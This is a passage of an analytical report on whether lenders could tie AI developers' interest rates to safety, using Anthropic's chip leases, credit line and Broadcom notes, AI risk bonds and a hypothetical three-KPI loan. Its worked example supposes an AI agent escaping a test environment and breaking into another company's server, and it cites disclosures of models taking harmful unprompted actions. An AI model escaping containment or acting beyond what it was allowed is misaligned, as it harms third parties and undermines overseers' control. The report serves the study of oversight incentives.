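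So a senior lender is mostly judging Broadcom's credit and has little reason to negotiate over how Anthropic tests its models. Investors in the data-centre bonds are in a similar position, because Google has agreed to support the rent if Fluidstack defaults, though only once the buildings are operating. Bloomberg's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres* quotes John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management as saying of most such issuers that "we're effectively taking the credit risk of the Mag Seven", meaning the largest US technology companies.

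Junior lenders in the June deal receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders, which gives a rough idea of what Broadcom's support is worth. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper bound, because A2 lenders also get repaid first.

Senior lenders still face some risk. An accident bad enough to bankrupt Anthropic might also lead governments to restrict AI training. The chips would then be worth much less, and Broadcom would lose sales just as it had to pay out on its guarantees. Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it supported several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

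### The October deal leaves more lenders exposed

The second chip deal, Project North Star, has the same structure. A new SPV will buy about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the senior debt, which Khaleej Times puts at about $43.5 billion out of $63 billion. Broadcom again supports it.

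Mint reports that the $18 billion of junior debt depends on Anthropic's rent and has no guarantee from Broadcom. The investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $9 billion of this at 10 percent interest, plus fees and a discount on the price. Borrowers with similar ratings usually pay about 7 percent in public bond markets.

Junior debt rose from 13 percent of the June borrowing to about 29 percent of the October package. Across the two deals, $22.5 billion now depends on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of its chips. Junior lenders are therefore the natural group to ask for safety terms. They also had enough bargaining power to get 1.5 percentage points more than in June. But Mint attributes this increase to worries about the industry's infrastructure spending, and there is no sign that anyone also asked for a safety promise.

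It may still be possible to add a safety term. The other $9 billion of junior debt was due to go to further investors in the months after the deal, and the debt may later trade on a market for large institutions. Adding the term would be much easier before the debt is more widely held, because the SPV would have only a few lenders to persuade.

### The loan, the lease or the guarantee?

A safety term in the SPV's loan would cost Anthropic money only if the rent rose along with the interest. Suppose the interest rate on the $24 billion of A2 notes rose by 5 basis points whenever Anthropic missed a safety target. The SPV would owe another $12 million a year, but its only income is the rent. If the rent stayed the same, the $12 million would come out of the money left for the junior lenders and the SPV's owner.

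The **lease** is a better place for safety terms, because Anthropic signs it. If Anthropic missed its target, the rent could rise by $12 million, and the SPV could pass the increase on to its lenders under the loan. For a discount, the lenders would accept less interest so that the SPV could afford to charge less rent. The lease and the loan would have to name the same KPI, verifier and dates, or the SPV could owe its lenders money that Anthropic did not owe the SPV.

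A lease could also let the SPV take the chips back after a serious safety breach. Lenders would probably hate this, because it would cut off the rent that repays them, and repayment would then depend on finding someone else who wanted the chips.

The **guarantee** involves the party with the most to lose. When the chips sell for $18 billion, Broadcom loses $12 billion and the junior lenders $4.5 billion. Broadcom could charge Anthropic a fee for its support and reduce the fee when Anthropic meets a safety target. It should not be able to withdraw the support after a breach, because senior lenders would then lose their protection just when they needed it, and the debt would presumably lose its investment-grade rating. (Ratings of BBB- and above count as investment grade, and lower ratings as "junk".)

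However, Broadcom earns money when Anthropic buys more chips, which weakens its incentive to enforce a safety term. Google, which supports the rent on Anthropic's data centres, would be an even more awkward choice, because a safety term could give it the right to see a direct competitor's internal test results. An independent verifier would have to see the results instead and tell Google only whether Anthropic had met the target.

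Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana avoids much of this difficulty. A joint venture 80 percent owned by the fund manager Blue Owl sold $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. Meta rents the building and can leave every four years. If it leaves, Blue Owl sells the data centre and Meta covers any shortfall, so the bondholders rely on Meta either way. A safety term in the lease would apply to the right company, because Meta also decides how to test its own models. But the bondholders already have a promise from a company rated AA-, so they would have little reason to worry about one badly behaved model.

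### Debt that Anthropic owes directly

Anthropic's own credit line needs none of these extra contracts. It is a five-year revolving facility, so the company can borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. The limit was $2.5 billion when the line opened in May 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley raised it to $15 billion in September 2026.

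The margin already depends on outsiders' judgment of Anthropic's credit. It is 0.75 percentage points at a rating of A and 1.25 points at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the full $15 billion, the difference would be $75 million a year. The banks also hold guarantees and security over assets, and will release both if at least two of the three main rating agencies give Anthropic an investment-grade rating.

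This is close to what a safety term would need, because the contract already has a table of margins, an outside assessor and a rule for when assessors disagree. A safety KPI could add a small adjustment to whichever margin applied. Five basis points on a fully drawn line would be $7.5 million a year, which may or may not be enough to change anyone's behavior.

Anthropic's credit rating is not a substitute for a safety KPI, because a reckless release that caused no damage would probably leave the rating unchanged. An accident would raise the margin only after it hurt Anthropic's finances enough for the agencies to act. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, expects the agencies to look at Anthropic's spending commitments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. The three main agencies had not published a rating by late November, but bond managers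 expected one in the BB range, just below investment grade. The smaller agency KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+ in June.

The credit line's main weakness is that Anthropic may never draw on it, so a discount could be almost worthless. The company raised $107.3 billion from share sales in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But it may still have to borrow. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic will probably run through its cash quickly if it cannot keep raising more.

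Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom ties the cost of debt to conduct much more strongly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent. Interest compounds quarterly, so after a year $1 billion of notes has grown by about $93 million at the normal rate and $136 million at the higher one. The difference is about $43 million, compared with $1 million in the earlier loan example. The breaches are presumably ordinary commercial ones, such as missed payments. Still, Anthropic has accepted a penalty of 4 percentage points for breaking a contract, so 5 basis points for missing a safety target is modest by comparison.

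The same set of contracts also has conditions unrelated to credit. Some of the money Google and Amazon have promised becomes available only when Anthropic meets milestones for revenue or computing capacity. A safety milestone would fit the same kind of clause, though suppliers that want to sell more computing power may be reluctant to add one.

### Do Anthropic's contracts mention safety?

Outsiders can check some of this in the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its share registration, which include the credit agreement, a chip lease and the financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Press accounts of these documents describe interest rates, security, milestones and voting rights, but none reports a covenant or a margin that depends on AI safety.

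This is fairly weak evidence, because the reporters wrote for investors and had no particular reason to look for such a clause, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. US rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as private and are not material to investors. A safety adjustment worth a few million dollars a year could easily count as immaterial for a company that took in nearly $17 billion in one quarter.

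An ordinary covenant could also cover safety without mentioning it. Credit agreements commonly require the borrower to obey the law, often with an exception for breaches that would not seriously damage its business. Under SB 53, Anthropic would break the law by violating its own safety framework, so it might technically breach such a covenant too. But the fines are small, so the exception would nearly always apply.

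The clearest safety provisions in the filing concern who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. This governance structure could well matter more for safety than a loan would, but it gives lenders no rights, and they cannot charge more if the trustees do their job badly.

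### How do OpenAI, SpaceX and Google compare?

OpenAI has relied heavily on its partners' borrowing. It also opened a $4 billion credit line of its own with nine banks in October 2024, with an option to add $2 billion. A much larger financing that involves OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle brought in more than 30 banks, according to Mint. A safety term in that financing would have to pass through at least one other company to reach OpenAI, and it would be difficult to get that many banks to agree on how to measure safety.

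OpenAI's lenders may also come to depend on guarantees. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* reports that Nvidia and Broadcom have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to companies that buy their hardware and rent it to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom's chief executive said the platform behind the June deal will serve OpenAI, among other developers. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so outsiders may not be able to read its credit agreements before then.

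SpaceX develops AI models and also rents computing power to its competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms running into 2029, Hindustan Times reports. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. A safety KPI in SpaceX's bonds could cover xAI's Grok models, because SpaceX controls how xAI tests them. But the money to repay bondholders also comes from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses and the rent from other developers, so Grok's safety is only a small part of their risk.

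The same is true of Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses. These companies could accept a safety term more easily than an SPV could, because the borrower and the developer belong to the same group, but their lenders have less financial reason to ask for one. To use the sustainability label, the companies would also have to show that AI safety is material to their whole business. For a company that serves billions of people, the effect on society is probably the stronger argument for materiality.

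### Data centres already have sustainability-linked loans

Banks have some experience with sustainability-linked loans to data centre companies. Aligned Data Centers, a US builder, took one out in 2020 with a target for renewable energy. AirTrunk, an operator founded in Australia, took one out in 2021 with a target for energy efficiency.

The usual efficiency measure is power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. If a site's computers draw 100 megawatts and its score is 1.3, the whole site draws 130 megawatts. If better cooling lowers the score to 1.2, the site draws 120 megawatts. A similar measure for water is the liters a site uses per kilowatt-hour used by its computers.

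These measures suit a landlord because it owns the meters and the cooling system, and a verifier can read the bills. They don't measure what the tenant does with the computers, so a site can score 1.2 while its tenant trains a dangerous model. A builder could try to promise something about its tenant's safety record, but in the Anthropic projects the builder rents to Fluidstack and may have no contract with Anthropic.

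### Has anyone priced debt on AI safety?

No loan or bond with an interest rate tied to AI safety was publicly known by December 2026. An unannounced one could exist. Loan agreements are usually private, the two chip deals became known largely through unnamed sources, and a lender could put a safety condition in a side letter that no regulator requires it to publish. A deal without a sustainability-linked label would also not appear in lists of such loans. But a developer that got a lower rate for being safe would have good reason to advertise it.

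Investors have pressed a developer on safety without using debt. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion in assets, asked Anthropic to delay its share sale until it had fully addressed his concerns about safety and governance. He warned that a catastrophic incident after the sale would be terrible for the stock. Anthropic opened talks with him and went ahead with the sale in November.

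## Would the price adjustment be large enough to matter, and would lenders agree to it?

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its November share sale raised over $100 billion more. A company with that much money is unlikely to change its plans to save a few million dollars in interest. A discount could still fund modest safety work and might have non-financial effects, but lenders would need a reason to offer it.

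### How much is the discount worth?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $7.7 million an hour. The table applies four changes in the interest rate to Anthropic's $15 billion credit line, assuming the company has borrowed the full amount.

| Change in interest | Cost per year | Time in which Anthropic takes in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 basis points | $7.5 million | 1 hour |
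| 25 basis points | $37.5 million | 5 hours |
| 50 basis points (the gap between an A and a BBB- rating in the credit line) | $75 million | 10 hours |
| 400 basis points (the penalty for a breach in the Broadcom notes) | $600 million | 3 days |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Three months of the 5-basis-point discount would have reduced that loss by only 0.3 percent.

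The discount is also small compared with the cost of delaying a release. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5 percent, each day of delay costs about $9.2 million in revenue. A year's discount of 5 basis points would cover less than one day of delay, and 25 basis points would cover four. A 30-day delay costs about $276 million. To offset that in one year, the interest rate on the full $15 billion would have to fall by about 1.8 percentage points, more than the whole margin.

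Many safety tasks cost far less than a delay. The 1,350 test runs in the earlier example cost about $227,000, so $7.5 million would pay for them 33 times. A discount of this size could reasonably pay for more testing or fixing an audit finding, but no lender should expect it to stop a release.

The 5-basis-point discount is worth only $750,000 a year if Anthropic borrows a tenth of the $15 billion limit, and nothing if it leaves the line unused. Banks usually charge a fee on the unused part of a line, and the contract could adjust that fee too. One basis point on the full $15 billion is $1.5 million a year, or about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

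### Could a small discount work through reputation?

Even if the discount were only one basis point, a safety term would require the developer to produce a safety figure every year, a verifier to check it, and the finance chief to explain any missed target to the banks. The board might then hear about an overdue audit finding that would otherwise have stayed with the safety team.

The evidence that this changes behavior is indirect, but publicity seems to have mattered in two cases. In the Wisconsin experiment described earlier, hospitals did more to improve when their quality scores were public. Tomei and colleagues describe a similar response from the video-call company Zoom, whose security came under scrutiny during the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom hired outside security firms to examine its product and introduced end-to-end encryption for all users, though no lender had offered it a discount.

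Publicly missing a safety target could also make a developer's other debt more expensive. Suppose Anthropic needs to borrow another $100 billion, and investors ask for an extra 10 basis points because it missed a target. This would cost $100 million a year, about 13 times as much as the 5-basis-point adjustment. This effect is probably the most promising way for a small adjustment to matter, but it works only if investors think results on the target help predict repayment.

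Anthropic's share sale gives some reason to doubt that lenders would agree to a price adjustment tied to safety. Anthropic disclosed in the first risk factor of its prospectus that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody directed, according to Mint. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The disclosure did not deter them, though they might have paid even more for a safer company.

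Reputation can also encourage weak targets. If a developer values announcing a "safety-linked" loan more than the discount, it will want the announcement whether or not the target is demanding. Tomei and colleagues say that inconsistent metrics in ESG funds have encouraged superficial compliance, and they worry about similar "safety washing" in AI.

### Does safety affect repayment?

A lender can estimate how large a discount safety alone would justify. Its expected yearly loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the debt it would lose. Suppose that meeting a safety target lowers the yearly probability of default from 1.0 to 0.9 percent, and that lenders lose half their money in a default. The expected loss then falls by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points, or 5 basis points. To justify a discount of 25 basis points, the probability of default would have to fall by half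 a percentage point.

Even a small improvement in safety could justify a 5-basis-point discount. But nobody can measure such an improvement from a few years of accident-free operation, so the bank would have to rely on judgment.

An accident could cause a default by driving away customers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Most customers pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). At the third-quarter revenue rate, losing the five largest would cost Anthropic about $17 billion a year. It has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months under its leases and purchase commitments, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

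Anthropic's cash could cover the lost $17 billion for several years, so a bank making a five-year loan could probably get its money back even after a serious scandal. Lawsuits are a greater danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering covering further claims with investors' money. In October 2026, prosecutors from eight US states sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing risks and using inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*.

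Anthropic has warned that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company thinks its existing insurance may be insufficient for claims over misuse by third parties or its models' own behavior. Without insurance, victims would have to claim against the same assets lenders rely on.

How much the banks would lose depends on who gets paid first. Suppose Anthropic has $30 billion of assets and owes $15 billion to its banks, $45 billion to accident victims, and nothing to anyone else. If the banks' security covers enough of the assets, they recover the full $15 billion. But the banks will release their security once Anthropic gets its investment-grade ratings. They would then share the assets with the victims in proportion to what each is owed, and lose $7.5 billion. The banks' exposure to a catastrophe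 would increase just as Anthropic's credit appeared to improve. A bank negotiating this kind of release should ask for a safety term in return.

Safety concerns can also affect when a developer raises money. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Sam Altman cited safety when he said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. A lender that expected to be repaid from a share sale would have to wait.

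However, a lender can't lose more than it lent. If an accident bankrupts the developer, the lender loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 billion or $10 trillion. So lenders have a financial interest in safety, but it's much smaller than the public's.

### Why lenders might oppose a pause

A pause can cost lenders money even if it prevents an accident. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. If it then paused new releases for three months, it would owe this one supplier about $9.3 billion while relying on older models for revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of how much it uses.

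Anthropic may also lose customers to competitors. The blogger thezvi attributes its slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A lender could reasonably conclude that falling behind is more likely than a catastrophe to cause a default. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, a position that probably suits its lenders.

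Stricter control of customers can also reduce revenue. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. On revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, that would be $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers may be other AI developers copying Claude's answers rather than people trying to cause harm, but a lender still has a reason to want the developer to keep the revenue.

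On the other hand, lenders gain less than shareholders from a risky release that succeeds. Suppose a release has a 90 percent chance of doubling the developer's value and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it, leaving nothing for anyone. Someone with $100 of shares expects to end up with $180. A lender who is owed $100 plus $6 of interest expects only $95.40. If waiting a year reduces the chance of bankruptcy to 2 percent, the lender expects $103.88 and should prefer to wait.

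Lenders would stop favoring a safety pause if it could bankrupt the developer. Anthropic's cash at the end of September was nearly twice what it had committed to pay over the next 12 months, so a pause of a few months would not threaten repayment, but developers with that much cash also have the least need for a loan. A smaller developer with little cash might default before it could release its next model, so its lenders would push it to hurry.

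### Standard disclosure for investors

If interest discounts are too small to affect major decisions, giving investors better information might influence where they put far larger sums. Tomei and colleagues propose that all AI companies disclose the same facts in the same way, so that investors can compare the companies. A developer would report its quarterly compute spending on each stage of training, on safety work and on running its models for users. It would also report how often it ran adversarial tests and the results.

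The proposal relies on a simple formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation of the possible returns, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If E is 12, σ is 10 and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth 7.

In the paper's model, a lack of information makes worried investors more cautious, which raises λ, but it may make investors caught up in a boom less cautious, which lowers λ. With the two sensitivities that the paper illustrates, raising the information gap from zero to one moves λ from 0.5 to 0.82 for worried investors and to 0.30 for enthusiastic ones. The investment is then worth 3.8 to the worried investors and 9.0 to the enthusiastic ones. A developer would therefore benefit from disclosing more when investors are worried and little during a boom. This is a good reason for lenders to require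 disclosure in the contract instead of waiting for developers to volunteer it.

Tomei and colleagues cite BP as a case in which investors improved a company's conduct. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP lost 55 percent of its market value and investors pressed it to disclose its risks more fully. But such pressure would be too late if it came after a catastrophe caused by AI. Disclosure would be most useful to lenders as a source of figures for a KPI.

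### AI risk bonds

An AI risk bond would put investors' principal, the money they originally paid, at risk. The developer defines a harmful event, such as its model causing a certain amount of damage, then sells the bond. The investors' money stays in escrow, an account that neither side can spend from freely. If the event happens, some or all of the money goes to compensate the victims. Otherwise, the investors get their principal back with a return.

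The academic proposal for these bonds includes a model of the return. An investor can put one dollar into a safe asset and get back r, or buy the bond and get back R unless the event happens. The investor thinks the event has probability p and would lose everything if it did. If a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

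Suppose the safe asset pays 4 percent, so r is 1.04, and a is 1. If p is 2 percent, the bond has to pay about 7.8 percent. If the developer convinces investors that p is only 1 percent, the bond has to pay about 5.9 percent. Halving the perceived risk saves 1.9 percentage points, nearly 40 times as much as a 5-basis-point discount, but on a $500 million bond this is only about $10 million a year.

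The perceived probability depends on three things:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

In this formula, μ is the average effect investors expect from the AI system, s is their uncertainty about it, and τ is the level of harm that triggers the payout. With μ at 0, τ at −4 and s at 1.2, p is 3.4 percent. If better disclosure reduces s to 1, p falls to 1.8 percent. But if that disclosure also contains bad news that lowers μ to −1, p rises to 4.7 percent, so a developer with bad news still has a reason to withhold it.

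The trigger is a bigger problem, because the developer writes it. A vague trigger would worry investors, but a narrow one protects their money, although the proposal assumes that they will demand a higher return for either. With s at 1 and μ at 0, narrowing the trigger by moving τ from −4 to −5 reduces p from 1.8 to 0.7 percent, so the developer would pay investors less for a bond that almost never compensates victims. A regulator or another independent body would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

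### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar bond that rewards safety more directly. An SPV would hold the investors' money, and the developer would pay the investors a coupon. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent assessment of the developer's safety practices. Unlike an AI risk bond with a fixed return, this bond could reward the developer for improvements it makes after selling the bond.

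The proposal describes three kinds of trigger. A court award would identify who was responsible fairly accurately, but victims could wait years for payment. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring a certain amount of resources on its own, would allow a faster payout but might not reflect the actual harm. Using total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of failures by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which the money goes into escrow when a measurable event occurs, and a court later confirms who should receive it.

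AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 to $500 million.

The fund would be small for a catastrophe. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than $1 billion of property damage, at least twice what the fund could pay. The safety incentive is small too. If each developer had $100 million of the bonds, and the index moved the coupon across its entire range from 10 to 14 percent, each developer's annual interest would change by $4 million, which is less than 5 basis points on Anthropic's fully drawn credit line. If the market grew to $5 billion, which AI Frontiers describes as possible, the change would be $40 million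 per developer. The index would also have to avoid the problems that make existing safety ratings a poor basis for interest rates.

Investors may ask for even more than 14 percent. Catastrophe bonds on hurricanes help investors spread their risks because hurricanes mostly don't affect the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves from that fall by betting against technology stocks.

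### Who should have money at risk?

Catastrophe bonds would give investors a much stronger reason to examine a developer's safety than sustainability-linked loans give banks. An investor with $100 million in a catastrophe bond could lose all of it. If the chance of that is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year, which is enough to justify paying specialists to investigate the developer. For a bank with $100 million in a sustainability-linked loan, a 5-basis-point adjustment changes the interest by only $50,000 a year, and the bank earns more if the developer misses its target.

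Bonds that use investors' money to pay damages after an accident might weaken the developer's own incentive to prevent one, because the developer might otherwise have paid those damages. An interest increase is much smaller, but the developer pays it.

A rich developer could instead put its own money in escrow. If Anthropic set aside $500 million, victims would have the same fund, and Anthropic would lose its own money after an accident. It would also avoid paying investors $50 to $70 million a year, but it could not use the $500 million for anything else. For a company with over $100 billion in cash, this looks better than either kind of bond.

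### Who could insist on safety terms?

Banks are unlikely to insist on a safety term. Morgan Stanley, which arranged Anthropic's credit line, also led the share sale with Goldman Sachs. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts 22 underwriters. A fee of only 1 percent on the $81.3 billion offering would earn them $813 million between them. A bank that wants a share of the next fee has little reason to upset Anthropic over a term worth $7.5 million a year to the whole group of lenders. It would probably accept a safety term that Anthropic proposed, because the discount would cost lenders little and the bank could advertise the loan.

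Junior lenders have a stronger position. On its $9 billion loan for Anthropic's chips, Blackstone will earn about 3 percentage points more than similarly rated debt usually pays, or about $270 million a year. That extra interest compensates Blackstone for the risk but doesn't reduce it. Blackstone could have offered to accept 9.75 percent instead of 10 if Anthropic met a verified safety target, a discount worth $22.5 million a year.

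The lenders' bargaining power may not last. Mint reports that the other $9 billion of junior debt could carry a lower rate. According to The Business Times, Anthropic can also issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, so it could turn down lenders whose terms it disliked. But the same newspaper reports that SpaceX's June bonds fell sharply in price immediately after the sale, which may make buyers of the next large AI bond more demanding.

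Pension funds have a long-term interest in safety, but New York City's attempt to influence Anthropic shows how little power one fund may have. The city's funds had about $7 million invested in Anthropic when comptroller Mark Levine asked the company to delay its share sale, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. This was about 0.002 percent of their assets. Levine also could not easily threaten to refuse to buy the shares. The city tracks the Russell 3000 share index, so its funds would automatically buy them once Anthropic joined the index, Daily Sabah reports. Levine told Anthropic that the White House safety accord was insufficient. The talks did not stop the sale, though they may have had effects that neither side has announced.

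Shareholders will have little more influence after the sale, because Anthropic's prospectus gives its founders' company a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A debt contract gives outsiders rights that do not depend on winning a vote. Pension funds and insurers are major buyers of investment-grade bonds, and they would have a chance to ask for safety terms each time a borrower issued new bonds to replace old debt. One fund could do little alone, but a group of large funds asking for the same term would be harder to ignore.

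A state-owned bank or investment fund could accept a lower return in exchange for greater public safety. Governments already use their spending to influence how companies behave. Tomei and colleagues describe how the US military's purchasing rules require suppliers to meet security and reliability standards. But a government that wants its country's developers to lead in AI may be reluctant to slow them down.

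In the United States, lenders would also have to consider political opposition. President Trump has called AI leaders' safety concerns "a hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Some states have already opposed environmental conditions on finance. In 2021, for example, Texas passed a law requiring state funds to sell their holdings in financial companies that boycott the oil and gas industry. The law did not cover AI, but a bank might fear a similar reaction if it refused to lend to developers on safety grounds.

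A small price adjustment is easier to defend than a refusal to lend, especially if a bank presents it as ordinary protection against default. The bank could also start with a condition the White House has already endorsed, such as the outside auditor in September's accord.

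## What would a full set of safety-linked loan terms look like?

The following hypothetical loan contract combines three measures that a verifier could plausibly check. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

A frontier developer borrows $15 billion from a group of banks for five years and draws the full amount. It borrows in its own name rather than through an SPV, so the company that pays the interest also controls the models. The margin before any adjustment is 1.25 percentage points.

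Each KPI lowers the margin by 10 basis points if the developer meets the target and raises it by 10 if the developer misses it. Three KPIs can together move the margin by up to 30 basis points either way, giving a range of 0.95 to 1.55 percentage points. This is far more than banks are used to. Slaughter and May wrote in 2023 that all the KPIs in a loan together typically moved the margin by 2.5 to 5 basis points for investment-grade borrowers, and by 7.5 to 15 for riskier ones.

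Much of the wording could come from the LMA's model clauses, which Clifford Chance's *Debt Finance Weekly* (2026) describes as a non-binding starting point for negotiation.

### The three KPIs

| | Critical duties | Incident disclosure | Audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Share of five listed duties that the developer met, leaving out any that no event triggered | Days from the first alert or outside complaint to a public summary, for each serious incident | Share of critical findings that the developer fixed within 90 days |
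| Evidence | Test logs, access records and release approvals | Alert logs, complaints and published summaries | The audit report and a new test of each fix |
| Verifier | A firm that the lenders appoint | The same firm | An auditor that the lenders appoint, with a second auditor rechecking a sample |
| Observation date | Every day of the year, with the result fixed on December 31 | The same | Every 90-day deadline that falls within the year |
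| Target | 100 percent | 30 days or less for every serious incident, and at least 32 of 40 planted incidents caught | 100 percent |
| Consequence | 10 basis points down or up | 10 basis points down or up, but no change if the developer had no serious incidents and passed the detection test | 10 basis points down or up |

The five critical duties are to:

1. finish the agreed safety tests before releasing a model or giving it to more than 100 employees;
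2. give outside evaluators an agreed amount of access and computing time before the same point;
3. pass a yearly audit of how it secures its model weights;
4. fix any critical weakness in a model's safeguards within 30 days and pass a retest;
5. keep complete logs of its AI agents' actions for three years.

The security audit and the logs apply every year, so there is always something to score. The details, such as the evaluators' hours, should exceed what the law and the developer's own framework already require.

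A serious incident is one in which a model enters a computer system without permission, someone steals model weights, or a model causes death or injury. The verifier can extend the 30-day period for security reasons. A year without critical findings earns the discount only if the audit met an agreed minimum scope and earlier fixes still work.

To carry the sustainability label, the contract would also need a baseline and a benchmark for each KPI. For incident disclosure, the baseline could be the developer's own disclosure times in earlier years, and the benchmark could be its competitors' times.

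### One year under the contract

Suppose one of the developer's agents escapes a test environment in March 2027 and enters another company's server. The developer publishes a summary 19 days after the first alert. It also catches 35 of the 40 planted incidents during the year, so it meets the disclosure target.

In April the auditor reports 12 problems, three of them critical. The developer fixes all three within 90 days, and the fixes pass their tests. But in September the developer gives a new model to 400 employees before the outside evaluators have had the agreed time to evaluate it. The developer has therefore met only four of its five critical duties.

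The net change is −10 − 10 + 10 = −10 basis points, which saves the developer $15 million a year on $15 billion.

It seems wrong to reward a developer in a year when it missed one of its most important duties. The contract can prevent this by cancelling all discounts whenever the developer misses a critical duty, while keeping any increases. The net change is then 0 + 0 + 10 = +10 basis points, and for the same year the developer pays $15 million more than it would at the ordinary margin.

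| Critical duties | Disclosure | Audit findings | Without the cancellation rule | With the cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met | Saves $45 million | Saves $45 million |
| Met | Met | Missed | Saves $15 million | Saves $15 million |
| Missed | Met | Met | Saves $15 million | Costs $15 million |
| Missed | Met | Missed | Costs $15 million | Costs $30 million |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | Costs $45 million | Costs $45 million |

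For a developer that meets the other two targets, the rule doubles the cost of missing a critical duty from $30 million to $60 million. (In the earlier example of a delayed release, the developer would lose that much revenue in about six and a half days.)

A minority of sustainability-linked loans have "ESG controversy" clauses. Slaughter and May explain that these set the margin at its highest level after an event such as an oil spill, even if the borrower has met its targets. In this contract, such a clause would cost the developer $45 million after any missed duty. If it missed one in January, it would have no financial reason to disclose incidents promptly for the rest of the year. The cancellation rule is better because late disclosure would still cost another $15 million.

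The loan's price is slow to reflect the developer's conduct. LMA guidance says borrowers typically report 120 to 180 days after their financial year ends. If the verifier reports at the end of April 2028, missing a duty in January 2027 first affects the developer's interest about 16 months later. The new margin then applies for a year.

The contract also has to cover incorrect reports. Under the 2023 model clauses, two directors sign a yearly certificate of the results, and the borrower pays the difference if a corrected certificate shows the margin should have been higher. Suppose the developer had certified that it met all three targets, and the verifier discovered the skipped duty eight months after the discount began. The correct margin would be 40 basis points higher, which comes to $60 million a year in interest, so the developer would owe $40 million for the eight months.

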